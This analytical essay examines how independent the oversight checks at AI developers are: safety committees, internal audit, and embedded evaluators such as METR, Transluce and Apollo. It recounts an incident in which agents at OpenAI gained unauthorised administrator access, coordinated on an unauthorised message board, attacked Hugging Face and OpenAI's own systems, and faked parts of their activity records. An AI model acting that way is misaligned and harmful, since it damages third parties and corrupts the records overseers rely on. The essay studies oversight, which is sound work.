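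A manager may not welcome a public market price that contradicts her timetable, and she can't easily find out the reasons behind it. The price is also only a forecast. If it implies a 30% chance of a June launch, she still has to decide whether to add staff, drop features or wait.

### Have AI developers tried any of this?

AI developers have published little about using these methods to make decisions about their models. The research on Google's prediction markets covered ordinary business questions and predates today's chatbots.

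OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 might speed up the race between developers and lower safety standards, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). Before the release, it recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect these risks. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, and so would a quieter launch. OpenAI released the model and published the system card in March 2023.

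OpenAI may have had other reasons not to wait, so this doesn't mean that it ignored good advice. Nobody can score the forecast, because we can't see what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-4 in September. A developer will learn more about how accurate its forecasters are by asking them questions that will have an answer whatever it decides, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by a given date.

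Anthropic also collected internal judgements when it surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, but it followed up only the answers that suggested greater risk. Asking staff for exact probabilities, and recording them before anyone discussed them, would have avoided most of that problem and let Anthropic check later who had been right.

A proper trial would be difficult because a developer releases few models. Suppose an assigned critic would cut the share of releases that go badly from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an improvement, a developer would need about 200 releases with a critic and 200 without. A trial would be easier for decisions the developer makes more often, such as whether to let a test continue after an alert.

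The insurer could run a trial more easily. Suppose it has 400 teams that each decide how to use the AI assistant. It could pick 200 at random, ask them to hold a premortem first, and compare their costs and complaints with those of the other 200 a year later. That would test whether premortems improve decisions, which the experiments so far haven't done.

| Method | Evidence | Size of effect | Main weakness |
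|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping executives who joined before the chief executive | Company records, in Landier and colleagues | Return on assets about 1.5 points higher for one standard deviation less dependence; losses after large acquisitions of 15% instead of almost 30% | A domineering chief executive could cause both the dependence and the bad results |
| Having top executives whom the chief executive did not appoint | 309 alleged frauds, in Khanna and colleagues | With all four appointed by the chief executive instead of none, fraud is 20% more likely and detection 12% less likely | Researchers have to estimate undetected fraud |
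| A friendlier board | Mathematical model, in Adams and Ferreira | None measured | Assumes that the chief executive controls what the board knows |
| Assigned critic | Laboratory experiments, in Schwenk's meta-analysis | Better than an expert's unchallenged advice | People think less openly than they do when the critic is sincere |
| Real dissenter | Laboratory experiments by Nemeth and colleagues | More and better solutions than with an assigned critic | Dissenters risked nothing by speaking up |
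| Premortem | Laboratory experiments | More reasons for failure, less confidence in a plan | No test of whether decisions improved |
| Prediction market | Markets at three companies, in Cowgill and Zitzewitz | Squared error up to 25% lower than experts' | Measures forecasts, not decisions; early optimism at Google |

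## How independent are the checks that AI developers have accepted?

A chief executive who holds a premortem or appoints a critic can ignore the result, and nobody outside the room will know. Safety committees, auditors and external evaluators should be harder to ignore. How independent they are depends on:

- who appoints and pays the people doing the checking
- what they may see
- who chooses the questions
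- who controls what they publish
- whether they can stop a test or a release.

Checks that are strong in some respects are often weak in others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can see far more than most outsiders, but its members are employees, and management can reject their advice. A university laboratory that tests ChatGPT can publish whatever it likes, but it sees only what any customer sees.

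### Safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and has more power than the advisory group. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, said during the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had also held up other releases, and he reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for the nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but noted that the public has few details about when or why the committee stepped in.

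The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 both left release decisions to people inside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy made the decision, but they had to inform the board before going ahead, which gave directors a chance to object. At Google DeepMind, the decision went to councils inside Google.

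### Internal audit

Directors also need someone to tell them whether management's reports are accurate. Internal auditors do this at most listed companies, and Schuett argues that AI developers should have them too. Auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers, which might help an employee who distrusts her managers but can't take company secrets to an outsider. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud, although well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. He warns that auditors slow a company down and help only if they can recognise bad practice.

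Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what the auditors might examine.

| Level | What auditors check | How fast their findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
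| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, rules for passing on warnings | Slowest | Low | Low |

The cheapest of these audits covers some of the failures that mattered most at OpenAI. An auditor could have asked who had to hear about an alert like the one in June, even without understanding how a model hacks into a server.

Gomez and colleagues note that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss two out of three releases. They recommend checking different things at different intervals. They also see advantages in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because permanent staff can handle secrets more safely and the specialists add expertise and some independence. Auditors could be given access to anything from policies and organisation charts to staff interviews, system logs and the code itself, with the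 most sensitive material kept in a secure room or available only for a limited time.

It's unclear whether any frontier developer has an internal audit unit that examines catastrophic risks from AI. Google and Meta belong to large listed companies and probably have internal auditors, but those auditors may not examine such risks. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' overall governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

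### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing on its models. METR could afford to refuse payment. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months.

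The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to that behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated. It chose to start on 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal services that day, and to end on 13 July because that was the day of their last serious attack on Hugging Face. (Some accounts give only 7 to 13 July, because nearly all the material came from those days.) But these dates excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies, so they couldn't examine why staff had let the June alert pass.

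OpenAI first gave the reviewers two days on its premises and about 285 records of agents' activity, which it had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and they ended up with about 1,300 records. To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity.

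Wijk and colleagues also interviewed nine researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. The three investigators couldn't read over a thousand very long records in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

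### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model had been trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they mark. These terms were better than those METR had received two months earlier. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

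The investigators admit they were also aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. They refused a fee, so they didn't depend on OpenAI for money, but they still depended on it for their sources and for any future invitation.

Even so, they told the public things that OpenAI hadn't. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had faked parts of at least 7% of the activity records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came out on the same day, gives no count of the agents and doesn't mention the faked records.

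OpenAI's post covers much that the investigators weren't allowed to assess, including the origins of the behaviour in training and the monitoring tools that weren't running during the hacking tests. In it, OpenAI says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", a stronger admission than the "could have" in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The investigators' account and OpenAI's aren't fully independent, because the investigators worked from OpenAI's records and their findings informed the company's analysis, as the technical report acknowledges. OpenAI also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings.

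METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR got many of the records and some interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

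### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

A test just before a release may come too late to prevent an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face problem, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do embedded evaluations itself, but the argument fits the timeline.

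In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to delivering it. In October it gave six METR staff laptops, office space and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute those cuts without revealing what they contained.

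UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's access to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Both have daily access, but bank inspectors work for a regulator that can order changes and impose penalties. METR can only publish its findings, and it is there because Anthropic invited it.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

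The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consultancy that it pays directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The choice is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian news report, says these criteria call for evaluators to be independent of the developer and would rule out, for example, those that own its shares or take its funding. Accenture may still do careful technical work, but if it finds something embarrassing, it risks losing a customer and a business partner, a risk METR doesn't face.

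### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of the kind that rewards a model for completing tasks |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation |
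| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix faults |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of the company's tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It may publish results only for released models, which is a serious restriction because the model behind the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

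One of Transluce's terms could matter more than any of these limits. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. The committee would get evidence from people who don't report to OpenAI's management, which the directors lacked in 2023. It could ask for a delay based on that evidence even if the public never saw the evidence. The arrangement also eases the problem with strict boards, since the directors learn the facts even if the chief executive doesn't confide in them.

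Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but its assessment is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Goodfire's independence looks weakest. Mowshowitz thinks its task resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

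Critics said OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves evaluators' staff and sets different terms for each organisation. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some screening seems reasonable for people who will handle valuable secrets, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The screening would be easier to trust if OpenAI published how many people it had rejected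 and on which of those grounds.

The narrow scope is a bigger problem than the screening. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's safety work has a serious gap, and that an evaluator finds 80% of the gaps in the areas she may examine. If she can look everywhere and finds nothing, the chance of a gap falls to about 5%. If she may examine only the areas where 40% of such gaps occur, it falls to about 15%, and if only the areas where 10% occur, to about 19%. A clean report from a narrow assessment could therefore reassure the public far more than it should. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

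By early December, METR had been inside Anthropic since October, and OpenAI had signed its four agreements. Transluce was due to begin its six weeks that month. The scope of a second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, was not yet agreed, and the terms of Transluce's plan for broader access in early 2027 were not final.

### Why developers hold information back

Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators' findings could leak trade secrets, and at first both sought significant control over publication, Reuters reported. An evaluator who works inside several developers would also be an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

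Developers can reduce these risks without controlling the conclusions. Evaluators can work on the company's own machines, as Transluce's staff will, and publish a finding with a general description of what they had to leave out. Evaluators may also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff wrote of one pilot that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so it couldn't have prepared a model for those questions.

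These methods don't help when the secret itself creates the risk. If a new design makes a model more powerful but hides more of its reasoning, as The Information claimed of Astra, a safety evaluator urgently needs to understand the design, but it is also a valuable secret. METR's agreement with Anthropic puts model design off limits. METR might still notice the effects of such a design by testing the model, but testing would be much slower than reading how the model works.

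Developers also have their own reasons to want outside checks. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that outside assessors add protection "against self-confirmation". That is a good reason to use them, and also a reason not to let the company choose all the questions.

### Promises and laws

The White House Accord of 29 September commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to independent evaluation, but it is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access, and Mowshowitz suspects the company is quietly retreating to the weaker commitment.

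Illinois will require more under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. These audits could fill the gap that Mowshowitz found in OpenAI's agreements. But developers will still hire their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, and the audits will check only whether developers followed the rules, not whether the rules are strict enough. Developers also have more than a year before the requirement takes effect, enough time for each to release three or four more major models at the pace Gomez and colleagues describe.

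Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and many frontier developers have done so. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages the most serious risks adequately, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can give that task to an internal auditor or an outside firm. This commitment therefore helps directors learn about problems, but doesn't guarantee them an independent source.

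### The checks compared

| Check | Who appoints and pays | What it may see | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Internal evidence | OpenAI | OpenAI | No, it recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | What staff supply, and Transluce's full report | The committee can ask for more data | Few details are public | It has delayed releases |
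| Internal audit, as proposed | The company | Potentially everything | The board approves the plan | Reports go to the board | No, but the board can act |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI agreed to METR; no fee | About 1,300 records, but not the main model | Both sides agreed the questions; OpenAI set the dates | The investigators, after OpenAI's cuts | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, whose policy is to take no fee | Roughly what risk staff see, but not model design | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | METR, after narrow cuts | No |
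| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled by October | Not settled by October | Not settled by October | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff; no fee | A few models and selected tests | Both sides agreed it; OpenAI decides on extra requests | Transluce, after cuts and only on released models | No, but it can go to the board committee |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | Non-public information | The law requires a check of compliance | The developer must publish a summary | No, the auditor reports |
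| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer decides | The code names the subject | Results go to the board | No, but the board can act |
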